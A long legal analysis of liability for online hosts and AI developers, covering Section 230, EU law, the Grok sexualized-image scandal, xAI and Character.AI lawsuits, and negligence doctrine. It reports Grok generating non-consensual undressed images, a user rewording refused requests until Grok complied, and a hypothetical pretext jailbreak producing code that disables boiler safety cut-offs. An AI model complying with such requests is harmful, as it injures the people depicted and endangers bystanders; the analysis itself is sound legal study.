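The main argument for immunity is that hosts would otherwise remove lawful speech. Suppose a restaurant complains that a review on a website is false. The website earns a few cents from the review, and its lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a court would order it to pay $50,000. Leaving the review up therefore costs an expected $500 before legal fees, so the website will delete it even though it is very probably lawful. Other businesses will then learn that complaining works. The Fourth Circuit relied on this reasoning in *Zeran* and noted that a host that receives thousands of complaints can't investigate each one.

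Critics of immunity argue that it also protects companies that profit from harm and could cheaply prevent it. A California federal judge used Section 230 to dismiss a proposed class action over fake cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs said Google had falsely advertised the store as safe, and the judge let them amend their complaint. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that courts had extended immunity well beyond the statute's text, including to hosts that know what they are distributing.

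The case for immunity is strong when a host carries millions of posts it hasn't read and can't easily check. It is much weaker when someone has paid the host to show an advertisement, or when a court has already found a post to be false. Section 230 doesn't distinguish between these situations, and the host's profits don't affect its protection.

### Conditional protection in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects a host from liability for illegal material its users store, but only if the host doesn't know about the material or removes it promptly after finding out. When a victim seeks damages, the host also loses its protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. A sufficiently clear complaint can give the host that knowledge.

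In the forum example, the European host would have to act on the bank's complaint or lose its protection. Even without that protection, it could still win in court, because the act leaves the question of liability to national law.

Under the act, a host that voluntarily searches for illegal material doesn't lose protection merely for searching, which addresses the problem Prodigy faced. EU countries also can't require hosts to monitor everything. The act denies protection if the user was acting under the host's authority or control, which resembles the agency test in American law.

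A host that can lose its protection after a complaint still has a reason to delete too much. The act tries to limit this by requiring hosts to explain removals to users and most online platforms to offer an appeal. The diner might get her review back, but only if she takes the trouble to contest its removal.

Removal after a complaint may also come too late. In August 2018 somebody placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

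In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that Russmedia was itself responsible, under data-protection law, for the personal data in its users' advertisements. Russmedia's terms allowed it to copy, modify and pass on the advertisements for its own commercial purposes, so it was doing more than storing them for others. Before publishing an advertisement with sensitive personal data, such as information about a person's sex life, a marketplace in this position must check that the advertiser is that person or has their consent, and must refuse the advertisement if it can't establish this. The court also held that the hosting protection does not excuse a breach of these duties.

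*Russmedia* concerned the older hosting rule, but the Digital Services Act also leaves data-protection law intact, so the same reasoning probably applies. Following the ruling would have helped the woman far more than quick removal did. But the ruling could also require a website to identify people who want to post anonymously, including those posting about their health or political opinions, which also count as sensitive data. A marketplace can perhaps check its advertisers, but applying the ruling to every comment on a social network would come close to the general monitoring that EU law prohibits.

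In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove one kind of content, non-consensual intimate images, within 48 hours of a valid request. It gave them until May 2026 to set up a removal process. But Baldocchi points out in *Defective by Design* that the act gives victims no right to damages.

### Who provides a chatbot's answer?

A forum can usually point to the user who wrote a post, but a chatbot's model produces the text at the user's request. The Institute for Security and Technology illustrates the problem of assigning responsibility with the example of an invented claim about a public figure. The user didn't write the claim, the developer didn't choose it, and the model isn't a legal person.

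One argument for immunity is that the user starts the process and determines its purpose. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who wrote about AI advertising, point out that courts have protected tools that work the same way whether or not a user's purpose is lawful. They argue that the developer of a generative model should be immune by the same logic, because the model also works the same way for everyone and its output depends on what the user types.

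According to GZERO Media, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked at a 2023 hearing that AI can generate content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and that such output isn't protected. His remark was not part of a ruling. Developers could argue that models only rearrange what other people have written. Law professor Eugene Volokh, cited in a Daily Journal article, replies that all human speech rearranges words and patterns people have already encountered, and we still hold people responsible for libel.

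*Roommates* requires a court to find out who supplied the unlawful part, so neither side's general argument settles every case. If a user pastes in a false accusation against his neighbour and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, the user supplied the libel. If he asks whether the neighbour has a criminal record and the chatbot invents one, the developer's system supplied it. In the bank fraud, the customer had the idea of impersonating the bank, but the model wrote the sentences that deceived people. Since a person can be responsible "in part", the customer's contribution wouldn't necessarily preserve the developer's immunity.

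American courts have begun to make similar distinctions. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), a California federal judge held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the court refused to dismiss claims over scam advertisements because Meta's tools had allegedly made the ads look better to attract more attention.

Two decisions from 24 March 2026 make the contrast clearer, because the same judge, Richard Seeborg, issued both. They concerned schemes to drive up the price of Chinese penny stocks so that the organizers could sell. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims saw advertisements for investment groups on Facebook and Instagram, including one that appeared to show the television investor Kevin O'Leary promoting a group (*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, Tushnet's blog, 2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool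 had generated text and images for the advertisements. Seeborg gave the example of a scammer who asks for an advertisement promising astronomical returns and receives new lines about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck". Meta's tool wrote those lines, even though the scammer inspired them, so Section 230 did not protect Meta at that stage of the case.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose faces scammers had used in advertisements without permission sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms had spread the ads. Judge Seeborg dismissed their claims, reasoning that the scammers alone had chosen the faces and invented the endorsements, and that Meta had merely supplied neutral tools for distributing the ads.

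*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June because federal securities law barred their state-law claims. They had overcome Meta's immunity by arguing, in effect, that they bought shares because of Meta's own false statements, and that argument brought their claims under the bar. Roommates.com also lost its immunity, in 2008, but won its case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

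Losing immunity therefore does not make a company liable. Baran and colleagues warn that if courts treat platforms as the creators of advertisements, plaintiffs could sue them directly for false advertising without having to prove intent. But fraud generally requires a dishonest state of mind, so even if the developer in the bank example had no immunity, the victims would still need to prove that it aided and abetted the fraud.

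Seeborg also considered whether a company knows about something that only its software has reviewed. Meta had argued that nobody there had noticed the warning signs because its review of advertisements was automated. He found this "confounding", because Meta itself had chosen to automate the review. Goldman's blog criticizes him for spending so little time on the difficult question of when a machine's processing counts as knowledge. That criticism is fair, but Seeborg was right that a company shouldn't count as ignorant just because it automated a job its employees used to do.

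### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. On 24 December 2025 the company let every X user edit pictures by tagging Grok in a post, and Grok published the results from its own account. Within days, large numbers of users were asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs that other people had posted.

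The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit critical of social media companies, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Its researchers used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images, found that 65% were sexualized, and applied the sample's proportions to the total of about 4.6 million.

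That is a reasonable way to measure the scale, but the category was broad and included people in swimwear or underwear. A count of finished images also can't show how many people had consented. Baldocchi cites Copyleaks, a company that monitors AI content, which believes the trend began with adult performers making images of themselves. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) cites a more conservative *New York Times* estimate that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images posted over nine days were probably sexualized images of women. Even if most of these were consensual, which seems unlikely, hundreds of thousands would not have been.

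On 8 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, whose plans started at $8 a month. Grok answered some requests to undress people by saying that the feature required a subscription and linking to the page to buy one. The complaint treats this as a decision to profit from the abuse. A more charitable explanation is that xAI meant to curb the abuse, since payment details make users easier to identify and a fee discourages casual misuse. Researchers estimated that Grok was still producing 1,500 such images an hour on 9 January. The earlier estimate of 3 million averages over 11,000 an hour, so output may have fallen sharply, although the two estimates may not have counted the same things.

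If xAI knew what many of those users wanted, selling them access was still hard to defend. The sales also tied xAI's revenue to the harm more closely than flat fees tied Cox's. A week later, xAI announced that in some places Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair ... is taking on his AI empire*, reports that the nonprofit AI Forensics found users could get around the restrictions through Grok's own website.

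The victims' suits could establish whether Section 230 covers such images. The lead plaintiff in the class action Berger Montague filed on 23 January had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed. The next day she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the image stayed up for three days and that more than a hundred people saw it. The plaintiff says X refused to remove it.

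On these facts, xAI has a weak case for immunity. Her photograph was harmless and a user asked for the change, but Grok made the offending part of the picture and then published it. Law professor Ari Waldman told Axios in *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026) that X would be immune for an image a third party had created, but not automatically for one made with its own AI tool. X would be an ordinary host if another user made the image with unrelated software and posted it on X. If a user reposted Grok's image, X might be immune for that copy while xAI was liable for making the original.

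The case is before Judge Pitts, who earlier decided *Forrest*. In late September he refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, sued separately over sexualized images of herself, some of which she said depicted her as a minor. She argues that Grok is a defective product. xAI then sued her in Texas, alleging that she had broken X's terms by suing in New York. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI reused abusive images to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

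In January the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The act protects hosts from liability for information that users provide, so if X claimed that protection for Grok's posts, it would face much the same dispute over who authored them. The *Russmedia* ruling might also prevent X from using the protection as a defense to data-protection claims, since the pictures showed identifiable people in sexual situations without their consent.

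### xAI sues a user

In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man criminally charged with sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and kept rewording requests that Grok had refused until he got sexual images from ordinary photographs, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes*. The company wants damages and a permanent ban. It also wants Harwood to cover the cost of lawsuits by his victims, under a clause in its terms of service, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

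If the allegations are true, Harwood deserves most of the blame, but his guilt wouldn't make him the only provider of the images. According to the company, Grok could refuse a request and sometimes did, so xAI had some power over the result. The clause in the terms of service is part of a contract between xAI and Harwood, so it can't take away his victims' claims against xAI. It only allows xAI to seek repayment from him if they win. If he has no money, xAI will bear the loss.

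The complaint also presents xAI as a company that enforces its rules, saying that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represents some of the victims, disputes how useful those reports are. It says the center found by early 2026 that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because the reports lacked information about the user. The firm also alleges that a man used Grok to make about 7,000 abusive images of his stepdaughter, and that xAI's report included only the innocent original photograph.

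### Images made through another company's app

Lieff Cabraser had first sued xAI in March 2026 on behalf of three Tennessee teenagers. Their case is the closest example so far of an AI developer allegedly causing harm through a separate company. A man who knew one of the girls made sexual images and videos of all three from real photographs, and traded them online for images of other children. The teenagers, citing the police, say he used an unnamed app that ran on xAI's model. He did not use Grok's own app or X, according to Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026).

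Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI tried to "outsource the liability" by licensing its model to other companies, often abroad, which sold subscriptions to people who wanted such images. This is an accusation about motive, and a developer also has ordinary commercial reasons to license its model. The firm's announcement of the suit, Lieff Cabraser (2026), adds that xAI's servers processed the apps' requests and that xAI earned money from them.

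Whose servers made the images matters more than the licence. If xAI's machines received each request and made each image, the app was a paying customer that passed on other people's requests, and xAI could have filtered the requests, checked the results or closed the app's account. The app's involvement would also do little for xAI's claim to immunity, because it adds another party that helped to create the images but doesn't remove xAI's own part. The complaint calls the result "the model's own creation", because an image generator starts from visual static and refines it in steps the user doesn't control.

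The position would be different if the app company ran its own copy of a model. The amended complaint adds Stability AI as a defendant because other companies built "nudify" apps on its open-weight models. Stability AI may never have received a request or made an image in those cases, so the claim against it has to depend on how it trained and released the models. In announcing the amended complaint, the plaintiffs' lawyers link third-party apps to Stability AI and don't repeat the allegation that xAI licensed its model to such apps. Two new plaintiffs say their abusers used Grok itself. Evidence about which model the Tennessee man's app used could therefore change who is responsible for the images of the original plaintiffs.

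One of the teenagers' claims could avoid Section 230. Federal trafficking law lets victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they knew or should have known involved trafficking. This is one of the few places where US law makes benefit central to liability, and Congress removed the immunity for some of these suits in 2018. In the Ninth Circuit, however, a website loses its immunity only if its own conduct violated the criminal trafficking law. The teenagers will have difficulty showing that xAI violated that law by running an image generator, even if they can show that it profited.

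### Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota's legislature passed a law without waiting for these cases. The law, in force since 1 August 2026, targets companies that provide tools for making realistic nude images of real people without their consent, but exempts tools that require substantial skill from the user. Victims can seek up to three times their actual damages, as well as punitive damages, according to the Minnesota House Research Department (2026). The Minnesota Legislature set a maximum civil penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a hundred images could in principle cost a company $50 million.

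The company sued in July, arguing that the law violated free speech. The US Justice Department supported the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) also calls the law too broad, even for people who dislike both Musk and nudification apps.

On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. To get such an order, a company has to show that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and xAI had waited about three months to sue, until just before the law took effect. Frank called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*. xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and the state has asked Frank to dismiss the suit. Grok had changed in Minnesota before the ruling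 (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*), so the threat of penalties had some effect before anyone had to pay one.

Section 230 could still limit what Minnesota can do. A judge relied on it to strike down a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes, finding that the platforms had nothing to do with making the videos, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Minnesota's law targets the companies whose tools make the images, but the bill leaves Section 230's protections unchanged, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. If Minnesota fines xAI, the company can therefore argue that its users provided the images, and a judge may have to decide whether they or Grok did.

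## Design: responsibility for foreseeable misuse

If a judge decides that Grok made the offending images, the women in them will still need a ground for holding xAI liable. Ashley St. Clair argues that Grok is a defective product. Claims about unsafe design, whether for negligence or a defective product, don't depend on whether the wrongdoer was the company's proxy. The victim sues the company for its own decision to release something dangerous, which is primary liability. She doesn't have to show that the wrongdoer was the company's agent, planned the harm with it or paid it anything. His act matters only to causation, because the company will argue that he, rather than the company, caused the harm.

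### Duty, breach and causation

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognizes. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies these elements to AI.

Most defendants don't dispute that they owed a duty of care, because modern courts recognize a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others. AI companies have more reason to dispute it. The Tumbler Ridge families, who blame OpenAI for not warning anyone, must overcome the rule that people usually have no duty to protect strangers from one another. That rule has an exception for those who increased the danger themselves, so a victim who blames a model's design is in a stronger position.

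A court may find no duty even when misuse is foreseeable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns argued that the manufacturers should have distributed their guns more carefully. New York's highest court ruled against them. It thought too many other people stood between a manufacturer and a shooting, and it feared unlimited liability. An AI developer is much closer to the wrongdoer than a gun manufacturer is if it answers every request on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model's weights.

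A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonably prudent developer would. Under rules based on knowledge, a developer can benefit from not looking for weaknesses in its model. The prudent-developer standard removes much of that benefit, because a developer that never tested its model can't plead ignorance of a weakness that ordinary testing would have found. Following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is careless, though Choi adds that the law wouldn't expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research.

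He also considers the gentler standard that courts apply to doctors, who are liable only if they depart from an established custom. He thinks it may suit AI better because practices are changing so fast. But a handful of companies would set the custom, and all of them would save money if it stayed lax.

To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury probably wouldn't have happened without the company's carelessness, and that the connection between them isn't too remote. Developers may argue that nobody could foresee what malicious users would do, but Choi replies that courts have sometimes found hijackers foreseeable. He gives even less weight to the argument that a model's unpredictable behaviour breaks the connection, since releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself careless.

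The last element is a serious obstacle for the victims of the bank fraud. Negligence law mainly protects people from bodily injury and property damage, and courts often dismiss claims for purely financial losses. The four hundred victims lost only money, so their negligence claim could fail however careless the developer was, unless they sued in one of the minority of courts that allow exceptions.

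### When a crime breaks the chain

A superseding cause is a later event that relieves a careless defendant of responsibility. Older decisions often treated any deliberate crime as one. In a Kentucky case from 1910, a railway spilled petrol in a street and a man lit a match. The court held that the railway would be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because it didn't have to anticipate a crime.

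Modern courts generally ask whether the crime was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If it was, the defendant can still be liable for the harm. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train carried an 18-year-old woman past her stop in Virginia. The conductor let her off to walk back through an area known to be dangerous, where two men raped her. The state's highest court held that the railway could be liable, because the danger of an attack was the reason it was wrong to leave her there.

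The same reasoning applies to anything people build to keep criminals out. A company that sells a defective lock can't blame the burglar, since burglars are the reason people buy locks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests because they expect some users to make them. When a refusal fails in a way the developer should have prevented, the user's bad intentions were foreseeable.

The harm still has to come from the risk that made the conduct careless. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a child is liable if the child shoots a visitor, but probably not if the child drops it on the visitor's foot, because the risk that made handing it over careless was that someone would get shot.

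Under the control test, a wrongdoer's independence protects the company. In a design case, the company can be liable even if the wrongdoer is a complete stranger, and the case against it gets stronger the easier his crime was to predict.

### A known weakness and a cheap fix

Suppose a developer sells a model that writes control software for heating systems. The model should refuse to write code that disables a boiler's safety shut-off. Before the launch, testers discover that it will write such code if the user claims to be working on a spare boiler in a laboratory. They estimate a 5% chance that someone will use this trick to hurt people, causing about $20 million in losses. A filter that checks the finished code would stop 90% of such attempts and cost $200,000. The developer launches without it. A customer with a grudge against his landlord uses the trick, installs the code in a block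 of flats, and poisons the tenants with carbon monoxide.

In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, expressed breach as a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Here P × L is $1 million. The filter costs $200,000 and would prevent 90% of that expected loss, or $900,000, so leaving it out was careless. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but it shows how the answer depends on the facts.

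| Version of the example | Expected loss prevented | Cost of the filter | Was omitting it careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $900,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| The chance of misuse is 1 in 1,000 | $18,000 | $200,000 | No |
| The filter also blocks $3 million of honest engineers' work | $900,000 | $3.2 million | No |
| The filter stops only 10% of attempts | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |

Even in the first version, the tenants must prove that the filter would probably have stopped this customer. That would be hard if he were a heating engineer who could have written the code himself. But his crime isn't a superseding cause, because the testers had warned of exactly this.

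The customer may well be unable to pay the damages, and American states differ on how much the tenants could then collect from the developer. If a jury puts 80% of the fault on the customer and 20% on the developer, some states would let the tenants collect the whole $20 million from the developer, while others would limit them to its $4 million share. In states with that limit, a developer can still save a lot of money by blaming the customer.

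### Defective products

Product liability law examines the product instead of the company's conduct. Under the original, strict rule, a person injured by an exploding bottle of Coca-Cola didn't have to prove that anyone at the factory had been careless. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that courts later found this rule less suitable for designs. Most American courts now weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, and some require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design. In the boiler case, that alternative would be the model with the filter, so the two kinds of claim would probably succeed or fail together.

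Sharkey favours product liability partly because victims can examine a product more easily than a developer's opaque working practices. Choi worries that product liability lets engineers distance themselves from the harm, and that companies will release models to communities of users and disclaim responsibility for what happens next. This worry is less serious because courts sometimes look beyond a product's intended use. In *Griggs v. BIC* (1992), a three-year-old had started a fire with a disposable lighter and injured a baby. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer could be negligent for not making its lighters child-resistant, even though it intended them for adults, because children foreseeably play with lighters.

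Manufacturers of components can be liable too. Sharkey relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers of ships' equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might similarly have to warn people or build safeguards once it learns that users are retraining the generator on abusive images of children. The comparison is loose. *DeVries* was a maritime case, and its rule covers products that need the dangerous part to work as intended, as the ships' equipment did. An image generator doesn't need abusive images to work. Ordinary negligence gives her a better argument, since a developer that knows about the retraining can foresee the harm.

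### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The case that comes closest to testing the licensed start-up concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who shot himself in February 2024 after ten months of conversations, many of them romantic or sexual, with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized Garcia's allegations, which she had to treat as true at that stage. Garcia alleged that the company's founders had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left to start their own company. In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with computing power in return for a loan note that it could convert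 into shares. In August 2024 the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google got a non-exclusive licence to its model and rehired the founders and several key employees.

The licence and the rehiring provide little evidence of who caused Sewell's death, because both came more than five months after it. The start-up also licensed its technology to Google, whereas the licensed start-up among the five arrangements uses the developer's technology. The deal suggests that Google valued what the start-up had built. To hold Google responsible for the design, Garcia needed evidence of what Google had contributed before Sewell's death.

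Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app. In Florida, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the part into the product and doing so created the defect that caused the harm. Google replied that the app contained none of its proprietary parts. Judge Conway agreed that Google hadn't supplied a component if the start-up had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the model was "invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the product couldn't have existed without Google's chips. On 21 May 2025 Conway ruled that these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed. She also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting.

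Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and characters that insisted they were real people. On duty, Conway found no authority for the argument that the company's control over its app gave it special responsibility for Sewell, but she accepted that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

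Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesman said that Google and Character AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed any part of the app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, fears that anyone who supplies a model for other companies' products could become strictly liable for the results and would therefore stop supplying it. He also thinks nobody can separate an app's design from what it expresses.

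The first fear seems exaggerated, because the victim would still have to prove either that the model was defective or that its maker took a substantial part in integrating it. But Conway based her finding of substantial participation heavily on Google's provision of cloud services, and many start-ups rent computing power. If renting it out were enough, a cloud provider could become responsible for the design of its customers' products. The allegation that the model originated at Google is a much better reason to let the claim proceed. Goldman's second point has some force for the way a character talks, which is both design and expression, but hardly any for a missing age check.

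This case will not establish whether the allegations against Google were true, because it settled. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with the start-up, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial about a child's death would do it severe damage even if it won, so the settlement does not determine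 whether Google was liable. Conway's ruling remains one trial judge's view of what a plaintiff has to allege.

In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney had offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to the company's intellectual property. Garcia had alleged that the deal with Google left behind "a shell of a company". The bankruptcy doesn't prove that, since the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems. But a family with a new claim would now have to compete with other creditors for any proceeds from the sale, which makes a claim against a component maker far more valuable.

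### The social-media verdicts

Juries have begun to rule on design claims against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A day earlier, in a case the state brought under its consumer-protection law, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety and set a $375 million penalty against the company.

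The Los Angeles plaintiff focused on features such as autoplay and endless feeds to get around Section 230. An appeals court had allowed this approach in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where the parents of young men killed in a high-speed car crash blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The court held that Section 230 didn't bar the claim because Snap could have made its product safer without altering anything its users posted.

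Meta says the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The content matters, since people wouldn't scroll for hours without it, but a platform's design can also contribute to the harm. Meta could change that design without removing any videos, for example by switching off autoplay. Plaintiffs in such cases are more likely to struggle to prove that a particular feature damaged a particular person's health.

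Meta and YouTube are both contesting the Los Angeles verdict (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). The trial judge refused to overturn it or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too. Meta has also said it will appeal the New Mexico verdict. No appeals court has yet ruled on either verdict.

Other cases have ended in settlements. YouTube settled the next California test case before trial, according to Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay as much as $17 billion over ten years to settle with 52 attorneys general, a week into a trial that could have cost it up to $1.4 trillion. *Meta Settles Landmark Child Safety Case for Up to $17 Billion* (Cobb, 2026) reports that Meta denied wrongdoing and that the deal needed court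 approval. The deal would also require Meta to set default daily time limits for teenagers and accept an independent auditor.

The verdicts are encouraging for people who want to sue AI companies over design, but they are an imperfect precedent for cases involving proxies. The jurors in Los Angeles didn't have to decide whether a criminal had broken the chain of causation between the company and the victim. In the boiler example, the developer would first argue that the criminal had broken it.

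### The EU's new directive

The EU has settled part of that argument by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the evidence makes likely.

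Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. If a burglar hacks a defective smart lock and injures the owner, the manufacturer must compensate the owner in full, even if the burglar is mostly to blame. Likewise, the 80/20 split in the boiler example wouldn't reduce what the tenants could recover from the developer.

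This rule helps only if the product was already defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts have to consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble extends this to some misuse, but its examples are machine operators who lose concentration and groups such as children. It is less clear that a model is defective because a malicious customer can use it to harm a stranger. The developer would say that a hammer isn't defective when somebody hits a neighbour with it. The tenants' best answer is that people don't expect a hammer to prevent misuse, but they can reasonably expect the safeguards sold with a model to work.

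The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. A European parent in Garcia's position wouldn't need to show that the model's developer had helped integrate the model into the app. But the developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design, such as its lack of age checks.

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as a manufacturer itself. The original manufacturer isn't liable for defects in the part the business changed. If a start-up retrains a model to remove its refusals and sells the result, people harmed by its customers should therefore seek compensation from the start-up first.

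Many victims of AI misuse will get no compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or loss of privacy alone, so the bank fraud victims' claims would fail here too.

### The anonymous downloader

Suppose the anonymous downloader spends an afternoon retraining an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses anything, then uses it to write the boiler code. The injured tenants can't find him. Could they sue the model's developer in Europe?

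The developer would first invoke the exclusion for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally qualify, but a company that charges for the model would not. Nor would a company that supplies it in exchange for personal data, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is harder to classify a company that gives the weights away to attract customers to its paid services. Calling that non-commercial would be odd, but the directive doesn't address it directly. Some open-weight licences also restrict how people may use the model, in which case it may not count as free and open-source software.

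Next, the developer would argue that the downloader created the defect. He wouldn't count as a manufacturer, because he never put the altered model on the market. Even so, a developer isn't liable if the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. The tenants would reply that the defect was a safeguard anybody could remove in an afternoon, and that this defect was present at release. Both descriptions are accurate, so the choice between them depends on how much safety the public can expect from a model that its developer deliberately gave people the means to alter.

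Choi considers retraining by third parties one of the stronger grounds for calling a harm unforeseeable under American negligence law, if the retrained model behaves very differently from the original. This argument is convincing when someone teaches a model an ability it never had, but not when they only remove its refusals, because developers know that people do this.

Foreseeability alone doesn't make a release careless. The tenants must still identify a precaution the developer could have taken, and it can't install a filter on someone else's computer. It could have removed dangerous material from the training data or offered the model only through its own servers. Keeping the model on its servers would have prevented this misuse, but researchers, small companies and people with confidential data would have lost the benefits of running it themselves. If an equally capable model was already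 available for download, withholding this one would probably have changed nothing. The first company to publish weights with a dangerous new ability therefore has a much weaker defence than later ones.

If ten similar models are available and nobody knows which one the downloader used, the tenants probably can't prove that any particular developer contributed to their injuries.

A developer shouldn't benefit, though, from having given up control of its model. The directive can hold a manufacturer liable for failing to supply safety updates that are within its control, so a company that hosts its model has a continuing duty, while one that publishes the weights may have none. Courts can reduce this advantage by judging the developer on its decision to publish. A developer that can't recall a model has more reason to test it thoroughly before releasing it.

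### Tools that anyone can abuse

AI companies can rightly object that nobody can design a general-purpose tool that no one can abuse. A model that can write a bank's real fraud warnings can also write fake ones, and a criminal can split a project into requests that each look innocent.

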